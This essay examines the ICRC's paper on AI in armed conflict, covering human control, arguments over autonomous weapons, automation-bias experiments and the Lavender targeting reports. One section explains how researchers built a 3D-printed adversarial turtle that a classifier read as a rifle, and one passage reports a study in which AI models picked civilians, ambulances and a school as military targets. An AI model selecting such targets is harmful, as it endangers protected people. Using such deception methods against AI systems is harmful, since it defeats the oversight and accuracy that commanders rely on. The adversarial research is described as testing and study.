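# The ICRC's human-centred approach to AI and machine learning in armed conflict

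## What does the ICRC paper say?

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is a neutral humanitarian organisation that has worked since 1863 to protect and assist people affected by war. Its *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* is a 12-page paper, dated 6 June 2019, on the use of artificial intelligence (AI) by armies and armed groups. The ICRC uses the paper's subtitle, "A human-centred approach", to mean that humans must keep control over tasks, and judgement in decisions, that may have serious consequences for people's lives. The organisation's journal, the *International Review of the Red Cross*, published an edited version in March 2021.

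The ICRC draws its mandate from international humanitarian law (IHL), which limits how parties to a war may fight and protects people who are not, or are no longer, fighting. Its core treaties are the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which every state has joined, and it applies equally to all sides, whoever started the war. The ICRC factsheet *What is International Humanitarian Law?* explains the three rules that govern attacks. Under distinction, a force may attack only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. Precautions are the feasible steps an attacker must take to avoid or at least reduce that harm, such as verifying the target or warning residents.

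Machine learning is the branch of AI in which a system's behaviour comes from its training data, whereas ordinary software follows instructions written by a programmer. An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human intervention after a person activates it. It strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a general "target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of vehicle. The user does not know beforehand exactly what the weapon will hit, or when or where. A decision-support system is software that analyses data and gives a person a recommendation, for example about whom to attack or detain.

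### How the ICRC came to AI

The ICRC has long assessed new weapons. *International Humanitarian Law and New Weapon Technologies* (Kellenberger and Spoerri, 2012) reproduces a September 2011 speech in which Jakob Kellenberger, then the ICRC's president, traced the subject back to 1868, when the St Petersburg Declaration banned certain light exploding projectiles. States have since regulated weapons through general rules that cover all weapons and through treaties on particular kinds, such as chemical weapons and landmines. Additional Protocol I of 1977, a supplement to the Geneva Conventions, obliges its parties to check whether a new weapon would break international law.

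Kellenberger distinguished automated weapons from autonomous ones, a distinction the ICRC later gave up. In his account, automated weapons such as sentry guns detect a particular type of target and fire, while autonomous weapons would learn and adapt, and might well prove impossible to build. By 2014 the sophistication of the software mattered less to the ICRC. *Autonomous weapons* (2014) is its statement to the first expert meeting held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons. The statement named the possible absence of human control over a weapon's "critical functions" as the central issue. Those functions are selecting and attacking targets, and even a crude machine can perform them.

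The ICRC (2021) says it has called for international limits on autonomous weapons since 2015. It later held two round tables on these weapons with outside experts. The first, in August 2017, covered ethics and led to *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (ICRC, 2018). The second, in June 2018, covered the technology and led to *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (ICRC, 2019). In the June 2019 paper, the ICRC applied the idea of human control it had developed for autonomous weapons to any military AI that could gravely affect people.

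### Where the ICRC expects AI in war

The ICRC says at the start of the paper that it is "not opposed to new technologies of warfare per se". It accepts that some of them, such as those that make attacks more precise, may spare civilians, but whether they do depends on how forces use them. Compliance with existing IHL is "a minimum requirement", so a new technology must be capable of lawful use and forces must use it lawfully. If a technology has unusual characteristics, states may have to clarify the rules or add to them. The ICRC also denies that military AI is inevitable. States choose whether to adopt it, and in doing so they must consider civilians, combatants who are out of the fight, and the wider standards of "humanity" and "public conscience" that IHL recognises.

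The ICRC then describes three overlapping areas of use, beginning with robots. AI may give more autonomy to unmanned aircraft, land vehicles and vessels, armed or unarmed. It may control the whole machine or a single function such as flight, navigation, surveillance or targeting. Autonomous weapons are the ICRC's "immediate concern" here, because people could lose control over the use of force.

The paper also covers cyber and information warfare. AI-enabled cyber tools could search for vulnerabilities on their own, or defend a network while automatically launching counter-attacks, and attacks could grow in scale and perhaps in severity. The ICRC suggests that some of these tools "might even be described as 'digital autonomous weapons'" and raise much the same questions about human control as physical ones, but it does not define the phrase or say which tools would qualify. Its concern about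 information warfare is more concrete. AI can produce false text, audio, photographs and video that people struggle to tell from the real thing, and civilians could be arrested, ill-treated, physically attacked or cut off from essential services as a result.

The ICRC calls decision-making perhaps the "most far-reaching" area of application. It regards decision-support systems as an extension of intelligence and surveillance work in which software now analyses large data sets. These systems could inform decisions about whom or what to attack and when, whom to detain and for how long, and military strategy, even the use of nuclear weapons. Faster and wider analysis may help commanders obey the law and protect civilians, but it may also lead them into worse decisions and violations. On detention, the ICRC points to the civilian dispute over bias and inaccuracy in the risk-assessment algorithms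 that police and courts use for arrest, bail and sentencing. It also foresees a "personalization of warfare", in which software combines sensor data, communications, social media and biometric records to determine who an individual is, whether an attacker may target them and what they are likely to do next.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The ICRC treats AI and autonomy as separate properties, and a system can have either without the other. Many air-defence systems have a mode in which they select and shoot down incoming missiles without human intervention. They are autonomous weapons even though they run on simple, rule-based software rather than machine learning. A drone that navigates by machine learning is not an autonomous weapon if a person still chooses its target. A decision-support system, such as target-recognition software, stays outside the category as long as it produces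 analysis for a human. If a force uses the same software to initiate an attack directly, the ICRC would in effect treat it as an autonomous weapon.

In its August 2019 report, the ICRC cites a non-exhaustive survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which found 154 existing weapon systems with autonomy in some aspect of targeting. Of these, 49 met the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon. Another 50 used automatic target recognition only to inform an operator, who then decided whether to attack.

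The ICRC later offered a simple test for whether a system is an autonomous weapon: does a person choose the specific target? Sentry guns at some borders select human targets themselves but need a person's authorisation to fire. The ICRC noted in 2021 that a software upgrade, or just a change of doctrine, could make such remote-controlled weapons autonomous. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) keeps the same boundary. It counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, excludes weapons that are autonomous only in navigation or in "locking on" to a pre-defined target, and leaves decision-support systems for separate treatment.

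A program that proposes targets to an officer falls outside the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon if the officer approves each target, even after only a brief look. The 2019 paper still covers such programs because the ICRC bases its general principle on the consequences for people, not on the type of machine.

### The ICRC's own use of AI

Before it reaches that principle, the ICRC discusses humanitarian work for about a page. It had built dashboards that use machine learning to scan large volumes of data about the places where it operates and help predict what people there will need. It was exploring facial recognition and automated name matching for its Central Tracing Agency, which reunites families separated by war. It was also exploring the use of satellite-image analysis to map population density for infrastructure projects in cities and to help document whether parties respect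 IHL. The ICRC makes all these uses subject to "do no harm", privacy and data protection, and human involvement in decisions that seriously affect people's lives.

The ICRC has put some of these plans into practice. On its blog, it has described tests of facial recognition to automate photo searches on Trace the Face, its website for people looking for missing relatives. *Adopting a Human-centred Approach to the Development and Use of AI* (Staehelin, 2025) reports that the organisation now uses visual recognition to identify missing civilians and combatants from photographs of documents, identification tags and written reports recovered in war zones. Its staff have their own chatbot, and it is testing AI for planning aid routes. The ICRC adopted an internal AI policy in 2024. In *Trying to square the circle*, Devidal (2024), the adviser who drew lessons from that process, admits that "it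 is hard to think straight about AI". The policy holds the ICRC to the standard it recommends to armies: according to Staehelin, humans must stay in control of decisions that affect people's lives, rights and dignity.

### The principle and the call for human speed

The ICRC's general principle is that people must stay in control of tasks, and use their own judgement in decisions, that could gravely affect someone's life in a war. This applies especially where there is a risk to life and where specific IHL rules apply. The principle matters most for decisions to use force, but it also covers arrest and detention. AI must serve and augment human decision-makers, not replace them. The ICRC concedes an "inherent tension" here, since developers build AI to do what people would otherwise do. Its reasons for the principle are legal (the law binds people, who answer for violations) and ethical (people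 should preserve some humanity in war). The ICRC also thinks human control is not enough by itself, because machine-learning systems can be unpredictable, opaque and biased.

As part of its human-centred approach, the ICRC suggests that AI systems may need to inform decisions at "human speed" instead of accelerating them to "machine speed", where nobody can intervene. Software can produce recommendations faster than anyone can assess them, and a person who approves each one without time to think is no longer exercising judgement.

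### What changed between 2019 and 2021

The edited version, the ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* (2021), went online on 18 March 2021. Most of its text matches the 2019 version word for word. The largest change concerns autonomous weapons. In 2019 the ICRC urged states to work out the practical elements of human control and asked them three questions. By 2021 it proposed its own answers, in the form of three kinds of control.

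| Subject | Question to states, 2019 | Control proposed, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | How much supervision, intervention and ability to deactivate must people have while the weapon operates? | Through human–machine interaction: supervision, and the ability to intervene and deactivate |
| Predictability | How predictable and how reliable must the weapon be? | Also through human–machine interaction: predictable and transparent functioning |
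| Task, target, time and area | What operational constraints must apply to these? | On the weapon: limits on targets, duration and area, plus deactivation and fail-safe mechanisms |
| Surroundings | What constraints must apply to the environment, such as populated areas? | On the environment: limits on situations and locations, notably where civilians are present |

The new scheme comes from a joint project of SIPRI and the ICRC. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) starts from the fact that an autonomous weapon is triggered by its surroundings, so its user cannot know the exact target, time or place. Controls reduce that uncertainty or compensate for it. For example, a commander might use the weapon only where there are no civilians, or keep civilians out while it is active. The 2021 list of controls omits reliability, which was among the 2019 questions,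 but the ICRC still asks for it in the conclusions.

The ICRC also made a smaller change to its text on decision-support systems. In 2019 it wrote that algorithmic analyses and predictions might lead to worse decisions, and in 2021 it wrote that "over-reliance" on them might. The new wording attributes part of the cause to people who trust the software too much. This correction is useful, but it narrows the warning, since a careful officer can also make a bad decision based on a bad analysis.

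The 2021 version adds a sentence to the conclusions, saying that the use of AI in weapon systems "must be approached with great caution". The ICRC (2019) had already used this wording in its October report to the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent. That report also defines AI as the 2021 version does, as computer programs for tasks that require cognition, planning, reasoning or learning. The June 2019 paper had used a dictionary definition that referred to tasks "previously requiring human intelligence", which fits less well each time a machine takes over another task. The ICRC's topic page, *International humanitarian law and policy on Artificial intelligence*, still uses the newer wording.

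Other edits cover events since 2019. That year, the ICRC could report only that the US Department of Defense had asked an advisory board for AI principles. By 2021 the department had adopted five, and the first commits its personnel to "appropriate levels of judgment and care" without mentioning control. The ICRC had also taken a firmer position. It now said it was "clear" that "limits are needed" on the types of autonomous weapons and the situations in which forces use them, though it did not yet call for a treaty.

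The editors kept one hedge, "may need", in the same three places in both versions. Two are about systems, which "may need to be designed and used" to inform decisions at human speed. The third is about the general principles, which "may need" more specific principles, guidelines or rules to supplement them. Elsewhere the ICRC writes "must", as when it requires that the tools of war enable combatants to fulfil their legal and ethical obligations. The ICRC therefore states the duty firmly but only suggests the design choice that would give people time to carry it out. A government could endorse human control, buy a targeting system that runs faster than its operators can think, and argue that neither version rules it out.

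## Why must a human decide, and does the argument hold?

The ICRC bases its legal case for human control on rules that states have already accepted. Its ethical case would apply even if a machine could follow all of those rules.

### The legal argument

The ICRC sets out its legal reasoning in a few dense sentences, which break down into four steps:

1. IHL places its duties on people. People carry out the rules, and people answer for violations.
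2. The rules on attacks require judgements that depend on context. An attacker must apply distinction, proportionality and precautions to the circumstances of each attack.
3. The duty to make these judgements belongs to the combatants who plan, decide on or carry out the attack. They cannot transfer it to a machine or a program.
4. Armed forces must therefore design and use AI for attacks in ways that let combatants make the judgements, whether the AI is in a physical weapon, a cyber weapon or a decision-support system.

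Hardly anyone disputes the first step. Additional Protocol I addresses some precautions expressly to "those who plan or decide upon an attack".

The ICRC gave some good examples for the second step in its 2026 position paper. A soldier putting down a rifle to surrender may look to a sensor much like one about to shoulder it. France and Belgium read a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada read it as a request to talk. A civilian who steals weapons from a base stays protected if the motive is profit, but becomes a lawful target during the theft if the motive is to help the enemy.

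The third step is less clear than it looks, because a duty can remain with a person while a machine does the work. A ship's captain, for example, stays responsible while the autopilot steers. The ICRC now accepts that machines may perform technical tasks, but it holds that a person must determine whether an attack is lawful and whether the machine's work is good enough to rely on.

### A bridge that civilians also use

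Suppose intelligence officers expect an enemy armoured brigade to cross a bridge tonight. Townspeople use the bridge to reach a hospital, and a water main runs under the deck. A commander is considering an air strike on the bridge. Software analyses drone footage, maps and engineering data and predicts that the strike would kill four civilians, cut off piped water to 9,000 people for a month and delay the brigade by ten hours.

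| Part of the decision | What software can compute | What a person must weigh |
|---|---|---|
| Is the bridge a military objective? | The probability that the brigade will cross, given its position and past routes | Whether the evidence of enemy intentions justifies treating a civilian bridge as a target |
| What civilian harm should the commander expect? | Likely deaths at each hour, homes without water, detours to the hospital | Which knock-on effects are reasonably foreseeable, and how far to trust the estimates |
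| What is the military advantage? | The length of the delay | What ten hours are worth in this battle |
| Is the harm excessive? | An answer only if someone first sets an exchange rate | Whether this delay justifies these deaths and the loss of water |

The last row is the difficult one. *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) lists factors that bear on civilian harm and on military advantage. Civilian harm depends on factors such as how many civilians are in the area and how well the weapon's autonomous functions perform, and much of that is measurable. Military advantage includes diverting the enemy's attention and supporting operational plans, which is much harder to measure. The paper gives no method for comparing the two. The ICRC's 2024 report on the challenges facing IHL calls the law "a realistic compromise between two irreconcilable values", military necessity and humanity.

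If a programmer set how many hours of delay justify each civilian death, the machine could produce an answer, but whoever chose that number would have made the proportionality judgement months earlier, without knowing anything about this bridge. A model trained on commanders' past decisions has a similar problem because it predicts what they would have decided and repeats their errors. The ICRC warns that algorithms trained on overly permissive targeting rules would kill civilians faster and on a larger scale.

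The commander's duty also continues after the order. If the brigade turns back, the bridge is a civilian object again, and the attacker must do everything feasible to cancel the strike.

### The ethical argument

The ICRC's ethical case, developed most fully in its 2018 report on autonomous weapons, has four parts. The first is human agency, meaning that a person chooses to use force against a particular target. The user of an autonomous weapon approves only a type of target, an area and a period of time. A person at the controls can hold fire when an attack would be lawful but feels wrong, whereas an autonomous weapon attacks whenever it detects a match for its target signature.

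Moral responsibility depends on a human making that choice. A military can always name an officer who is accountable on paper, but the ethical claim also requires the officer's intention to connect closely to what the weapon does. That connection weakens as the user knows less about where, when and whom the weapon will strike.

The argument from dignity concerns how people die as well as whether they do. Christof Heyns, then the UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, told states in 2016 that people whom machines select for attack become "zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons". The argument also covers enemy soldiers, whom IHL allows an attacker to kill.

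The fourth part, public conscience, comes from the Martens Clause, which first appeared in the Hague Conventions of 1899. Under this clause, civilians and combatants in cases no treaty covers are still protected by "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". A state therefore cannot assume that a weapon is permissible just because no treaty forbids it. Lawyers disagree about whether the clause is a binding test for weapons or only a moral guide, as the ICRC acknowledges. The evidence of public conscience is also indirect. The ICRC pointed to opinion polls, which by 2018 suggested general opposition to autonomous weapons, and to more than 30 states that had raised ethical concerns at CCW meetings. Human Rights Watch likewise found that governments cited the Martens Clause among their main concerns. Polls can change, though, and people may answer differently when their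 country is under attack.

Agency, responsibility and dignity do not depend on how often the machine makes mistakes. Even if a weapon hit only lawful targets, no person would have decided on each death. Georgia Hinds, an ICRC legal adviser, said in NPR's *Killer robots* (November 2026) that letting an algorithm make life-and-death decisions is "not something that you can fix with better technology".

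Sharkey (2018) discusses several critics of the dignity argument. One difficulty is that artillery crews have long killed people they never saw, and few would say that shelling respects its victims' dignity. Defenders can answer that the crew at least chose where and when to fire. That answer supports the argument from human agency better than the argument from dignity, and the agency argument is probably easier for the ICRC to defend.

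### Does autonomy help armies obey the law?

In *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), the United States told the CCW's expert group that existing IHL was a comprehensive framework and that autonomy could help forces comply with it. It agreed with the ICRC that the duties fall on combatants, not machines. However, it argued that IHL regulates "attacks", and that switching on a weapon may not count as one. It also pointed out that militaries fulfil their duties through a chain of command, so no single person has to make every judgement.

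The working paper, dated 28 March, describes three cases:

- An operator fires at an enemy air-defence system, and the missile recognises the system's emissions and guides itself in.
- A radar traces incoming shells back to their source, and a commander decides whether to return fire.
- A commander activates a system that shoots down incoming rockets, or lays anti-tank mines in a mountain pass, without knowing what will arrive.

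In the third case, according to the United States, the commander can satisfy distinction by aiming only at military objectives with a weapon reliable enough to hit them. To satisfy proportionality, the commander must judge that the risk to civilians from activating the weapon is not excessive. A system that singles out enemy forces entering an area might be more discriminating than a minefield or artillery fire, and IHL might then call for its use as an extra precaution. The United States also expected autonomous systems to keep logs that would help investigators and to record where unexploded munitions lay.

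The first two cases are consistent with the ICRC's argument, because a person still chooses the target. In the third case, the ICRC treats every strike as an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon, so the commander must make sure in advance that every possible strike will be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. The US approach allows the commander to weigh the overall risk, whereas the ICRC expects the commander to judge each strike. The ICRC does let the commander consider a wider advantage when several strikes serve one objective, such as disabling an air-defence network. It concedes that views differ on what counts as an attack, so states can contest its reading. In a 2024 submission to the UN, the United States still held that IHL "already provides the applicable framework".

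The duty to take precautions can also count against autonomous weapons. If a force could feasibly use a weapon that lets a person stop the strike, or that leaves time to warn civilians, the ICRC says the rules may require that weapon instead. Each side can be right about different weapons in different places. The US paper establishes that some autonomous weapons can be lawful, which the ICRC accepts, but not that human judgement is unnecessary. The United States itself expects anyone relying on a machine's assessment of a target to consider how often the machine mistakes civilian objects for military ones, what other intelligence shows and how urgent the decision is.

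### Would machines spare more civilians?

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks that human soldiers set a low standard. Arkin, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, gives six reasons why robots might eventually do better:

- They need not shoot first to protect themselves.
- They could carry better sensors than people have.
- They feel no fear or anger.
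- They need not force new information into a story they already believe, an error that he says contributed to the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.
- They can combine more sources of information in less time.
- They could report violations by the soldiers beside them.

Arkin argues that if robots came to obey IHL better than people do, armies might have a moral duty to use them. But he expected success "not soon and not easily", had tested only a prototype in simulation, and supported a moratorium until such systems met international standards.

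The lawyers Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman apply the same reasoning to policy. In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, they warn that a ban would replace the risks of these weapons with a less visible one, the failure to develop automation that makes force more precise. They would begin with the easiest cases, machines that fight other machines or operate where there are few civilians. In The New Republic's *Armed Robots*, they add that it would be "morally wrong not to seek such gains as can be had". They also predict that someone will sell a weapon that fires at anyone who is shooting, regardless of nearby civilians, because unlawful systems are much easier to build than lawful ones.

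Most of Arkin's reasons do not require the machine to make the decision. Better sensors, faster analysis and reports of violations could all help a person who still chooses the target. A remotely controlled robot can also take risks that a soldier should not have to. His remaining reason is that people are too frightened, angry, biased or slow to choose well. Slowness is a good reason to automate defences against missiles, where the target is an object and a person cannot react in time, but a weaker reason to let machines select people.

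The philosopher Robert Sparrow, whom the ICRC cites in its 2018 report, raised a different problem in 2007. He argued that a just war requires that someone can fairly be held responsible for each death. If neither the programmer nor the commander could control what an autonomous weapon did, blaming either would be unfair, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Arkin replies that a human must always bear responsibility. The United States agrees that using a machine excuses nobody, but adds that unintended civilian harm from a malfunction is not in itself a violation of IHL. Civilians could therefore die without anyone having broken the law. This is also true when an ordinary missile fails, so Sparrow's objection is strongest against weapons whose behaviour their users could not have foreseen. The ICRC also has a legal objection to those weapons, since it regards using them as equivalent to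 firing blind.

Peter Asaro, another philosopher the ICRC draws on, argued in 2012 that nobody may delegate the authority to kill to an automated process, however well it performs. He compared the decision to kill to a trial, which requires a person to consider the particular case. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow later granted that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than critics had admitted, but he still judged such targeting wrong for reasons unrelated to its results.

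If an autonomous weapon killed fewer civilians than any system with a person in charge, insisting on a human decision would lead to more civilian deaths. The ICRC replied in 2018 that claims of such an advantage lacked evidence and held only in particular contexts, whereas the concern about dignity is universal. That was a fair answer about the weapons of the time, but it leaves open what the ICRC would say if that evidence emerged.

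### How late must human control reach?

A commander who studies a weapon, tests it and sends it into a suitable area has made a judgement, and the third step of the legal argument might require nothing more. The ICRC's own reading of the law partly supports this view. If an attack begins when the weapon is activated, a person can make the required assessment before the weapon has found a target. The ICRC also does not claim that IHL always requires someone to approve each target.

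It replies that an early judgement counts only if it is still correct when the weapon strikes. An enemy warship is a military objective today and will almost certainly still be one in six hours. A civilian truck that an army has borrowed to carry troops is a lawful target only while the army is using it that way. A soldier can go from lawful target to protected casualty in seconds. The faster a target's legal status can change, the later the human judgement has to come, or the more tightly the user must limit the weapon's area and running time. The duty to cancel an attack also means that someone must supervise the weapon or, where nobody can intervene, that the weapon must deactivate itself. This gives the law a workable test and explains why the same software may be acceptable against a submarine but unacceptable in a town.

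### Is "human control" too vague?

After the CCW meetings of 2014 to 2016, the ICRC observed that states broadly agreed on "meaningful", "appropriate" or "effective" human control but were less clear about its type and degree. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) credit the phrase "meaningful human control" with a "constructive ambiguity" that keeps discussion going, but concede that the phrase still has to be defined. The United States prefers another standard. In *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), it refers to "appropriate levels of human judgment" and asks that weapons do what their commanders intend. A weapon that faithfully carries out a very general order might meet that standard.

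A legal rule can be vague and still be useful. Armies apply the terms "excessive" and "feasible" every day, though both are also vague. For autonomous weapons, the three kinds of control that the ICRC had proposed by 2021 also give an inspector something concrete to check. The objection about vagueness is stronger for decision-support systems, because neither version of the ICRC's paper specifies how much time an officer needs, what the officer must see or how often the officer should be able to disagree.

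### What the law settles and what it leaves to ethics

On its own, the legal argument shows that someone must judge whether an attack is lawful, understand the weapon well enough to foresee its effects, and limit its use so that the judgement remains valid. It rules out weapons whose effects the user cannot predict. It does not show that a person must choose every target, or that a machine may never kill a soldier. The ICRC's 2026 paper illustrates this limit, because it expressly leaves out ethics and the Martens Clause. On legal grounds alone, the ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a significant risk of violations. That is a strong practical case for banning such weapons, but it depends on what sensors and software can do, and both may improve.

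An unconditional rule against machines that select people needs the ethical argument. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems & the dictates of public conscience* (2017) also separates law from ethics, saying that states should require enough human control to comply with IHL "at a minimum", plus any further control that ethics demands. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* treats ethics as the better basis for a ban, because the argument from distinction is more open to "technological fixes". But a government can reject the ICRC's view of dignity and read the Martens Clause as moral guidance only. It can then accept the whole legal argument and still build a weapon that selects human targets, provided it can show that every strike would be lawful.

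## Has the evidence borne out the paper's warnings?

To show that every strike by a weapon that selects human targets would be lawful, a government would need software that rarely makes mistakes and people who notice when it does. The ICRC doubted that armies could count on either. Since 2019, researchers have tested both, and armies have used AI to find targets in several wars.

### The ICRC's doubts about the software

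Even the developer of a machine-learning system may not know exactly what it has learned. The ICRC warned that such a system may respond differently to the same situation, and that the problem gets worse if the system keeps learning after deployment. Many of these systems are also opaque, so the user cannot tell how they reached an output. Biased training data can skew the results, and good data about war is scarce.

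Another weakness of machine vision is the "semantic gap". Software can label tanks correctly in thousands of pictures without any concept of a tank, so it can make mistakes no person would. The ICRC also expected enemies to exploit these weaknesses by deceiving each other's systems.

In its August 2019 report on the technology, the ICRC separated reliability from predictability. Reliability is how often a system fails, and predictability is how well the user can foresee what it will do in a particular case. Even if a system rarely fails, its user may have no way of knowing whether it will fail on the next target.

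### How a turtle became a rifle

The ICRC's example of deception comes from *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017). Other researchers had already fooled image classifiers by making tiny changes to a flat picture, but this usually failed once the camera moved or the light changed. Athalye and colleagues solved the problem by accounting for differences in camera position and lighting when they calculated their alterations.

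They started with a digital model of a turtle and a randomly chosen false label, "rifle". A program then adjusted the colours on the turtle's surface step by step. At each step it rendered the turtle at random angles and distances and in different light, with simulated camera noise and printing errors. It then changed the colours to raise the average log-probability that the classifier gave to "rifle", minus a penalty for visible differences from the original pattern.

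The researchers 3D-printed the result and photographed it 100 times from many viewpoints. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, some other wrong object in 16 and a turtle in two. It labelled a baseball made in the same way "espresso" in 59 of 100 photographs, but recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time.

The classifier was standard for its time, and the researchers had full access to its internal calculations, which an enemy would rarely have for a military system. The study showed that a physical object can fool machine vision from almost any angle, but it is weak evidence about how easily an army could fool the systems of 2026.

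### What the best models still get wrong

Current models are far better at interpreting images, but they are inconsistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated attempts and close variants of a question.

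Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with visual perception than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 questions about images, also found consistent weaknesses on visual tasks that are easy for people.

These results probably understate how well the models perform in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development. They also tested general-purpose models, while military target-recognition software is trained differently and processes different images. Even so, small error rates matter at military scale. If a system classified 1,000 vehicles a day with 97% accuracy, it would mislabel 30 of them, and its users would not know which ones.

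The warning about the semantic gap has weakened most. The turtle classifier could only match a picture to a fixed list of labels, whereas the best models of 2026 answer open questions about a scene and usually get them right. Whether they "understand" the scene now matters less for judging their performance. But they still make mistakes that almost no person would make, and they are still unpredictable in the sense that matters to a commander. The top five models reached 100% when given four tries, so they could solve the problems but did not do so every time.

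Neither benchmark measures opacity, bias or resistance to deception, so better scores on easy questions are no reason to drop the warnings about them. A system with accurate vision can still choose an unlawful target. NEWSru.co.il's *ИИ выбирал мирных жителей, скорые и школу в Иране* (2026) reports on a study by the testing company Vals AI in which AI chose civilians, ambulances and a school in Iran as military targets. Existing safeguards did not always prevent this.

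### Four problems for the person in charge

A human supervisor might catch these errors, but the ICRC named four reasons why supervision can fail:

- Situational awareness is the operator's knowledge of what the system is doing at the moment they need to step in. Someone who has watched a screen passively for hours may not have it.
- The operator also needs enough time to intervene effectively.
- Automation bias leads people to trust the system more than it deserves.
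- The "moral buffer" is the tendency to shift responsibility for a decision onto the machine.

The ICRC therefore called human supervision "not a panacea". It said the operator also needs a physical control or a communication link that works.

In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot air-defence missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Established practice had made the automated settings the default, according to *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). Trusting a machine too little can also kill people. Before the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026). Researchers call the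 tendency to reject good advice from a machine "algorithm aversion".

### Do people trust the machine too much?

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each participant had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, right or wrong at random, from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer.

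People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20% chance of changing an answer after AI advice. The chance peaked at 25% among people with somewhat more and fell to 16% among those with the most. A little knowledge seems to make people overconfident in AI. But this measure counts every change of answer, including sensible changes after correct advice, so it is only indirect evidence of automation bias.

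Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier study. They counted how often each group followed wrong AI advice, which was in 3.9% of trials for the cadets and 9.0% for the public. These percentages are low partly because they include trials in which the advice was correct. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that when the advice was wrong, cadets had an 8.3% chance of following it and the public had an 18.2% chance.

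Both groups rejected correct advice much more often, cadets in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. Some may simply have been confident in their first answer. The cadets' training may explain why they followed bad advice less often than the public, but the experiment cannot prove it, and the public had taken the test in 2022, before ChatGPT made many people familiar with AI. The cadets were also identifying aircraft for a small course bonus, which is very different from an officer's decision to approve an air strike.

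A newer experiment came closer to real targeting. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a detailed replica of a military's AI targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike based on information from human intelligence officers than on information from the software. The gap was largest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

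This is the best evidence so far against the assumption that officers will approve whatever the computer suggests. But it mainly compares trust in software with trust in human analysts, and an officer could be slightly more suspicious of the software and still miss most of its errors. Participants were also more willing to accept the software's advice when they had more detailed information, which helps only if the advice is good. A reader of Bruce Schneier's blog post about the study, *AI for Military Support* (2026), wondered whether participants had acted differently because they were being observed.

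Better software may make automation bias harder to prevent. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. Someone who has seen the system get 200 targets right has little reason to check the next one carefully.

### Lavender

In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* and the Hebrew site Local Call published an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham of Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying suspected militants. According to Progressive Hub, which reposted part of the investigation, its sources were six Israeli intelligence officers with first-hand involvement in using AI to generate targets in Gaza.

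According to Fortune (2024), Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from one to 100 based on how many characteristics they shared with known militants. It reportedly listed as many as 37,000 people at one point. The underlying data included some Palestinian civil defence workers. Software that learns from such data may treat a rescue worker's habits as signs of militancy, which could plausibly lead to the bias the ICRC had warned about.

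The investigation also described very little checking. In the passage Longreads (2024) quotes, one officer spent about "20 seconds" on each target, just enough to confirm that the person was male. The army knew the system made errors in about 10% of cases. Checking a target's sex would catch women whom Lavender had listed by mistake, but it would miss men wrongly listed as militants.

If officers had spent 20 seconds reviewing each of the 37,000 people, the work would have taken about 206 hours. If one entry in ten was wrong, about 3,700 people on the list did not belong there. The table shows how long a team of ten officers, each working ten hours a day, would need for slower reviews.

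| Review time per person | Total hours for 37,000 people | Days for ten officers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 | 2 |
| 5 minutes | 3,083 | 31 |
| 1 hour | 37,000 | 370 |

The table shows why it is hard to review a long list carefully in a fast-moving war, but its figures are not an estimate of what happened. The investigation does not establish that officers reviewed everyone on the list or that the army attacked everyone on it, and the 20-second figure comes from one person's account of their own routine.

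The Israeli military disputed the account of human involvement. It confirmed that its intelligence officers use AI but called the output advisory and said that people make the key targeting decisions (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). Nover notes in *Israel's lethal AI* that the military did not deny that Lavender exists. The military's reply and the officers' testimony can both be true, because an officer who approves a name after 20 seconds has formally made the decision.

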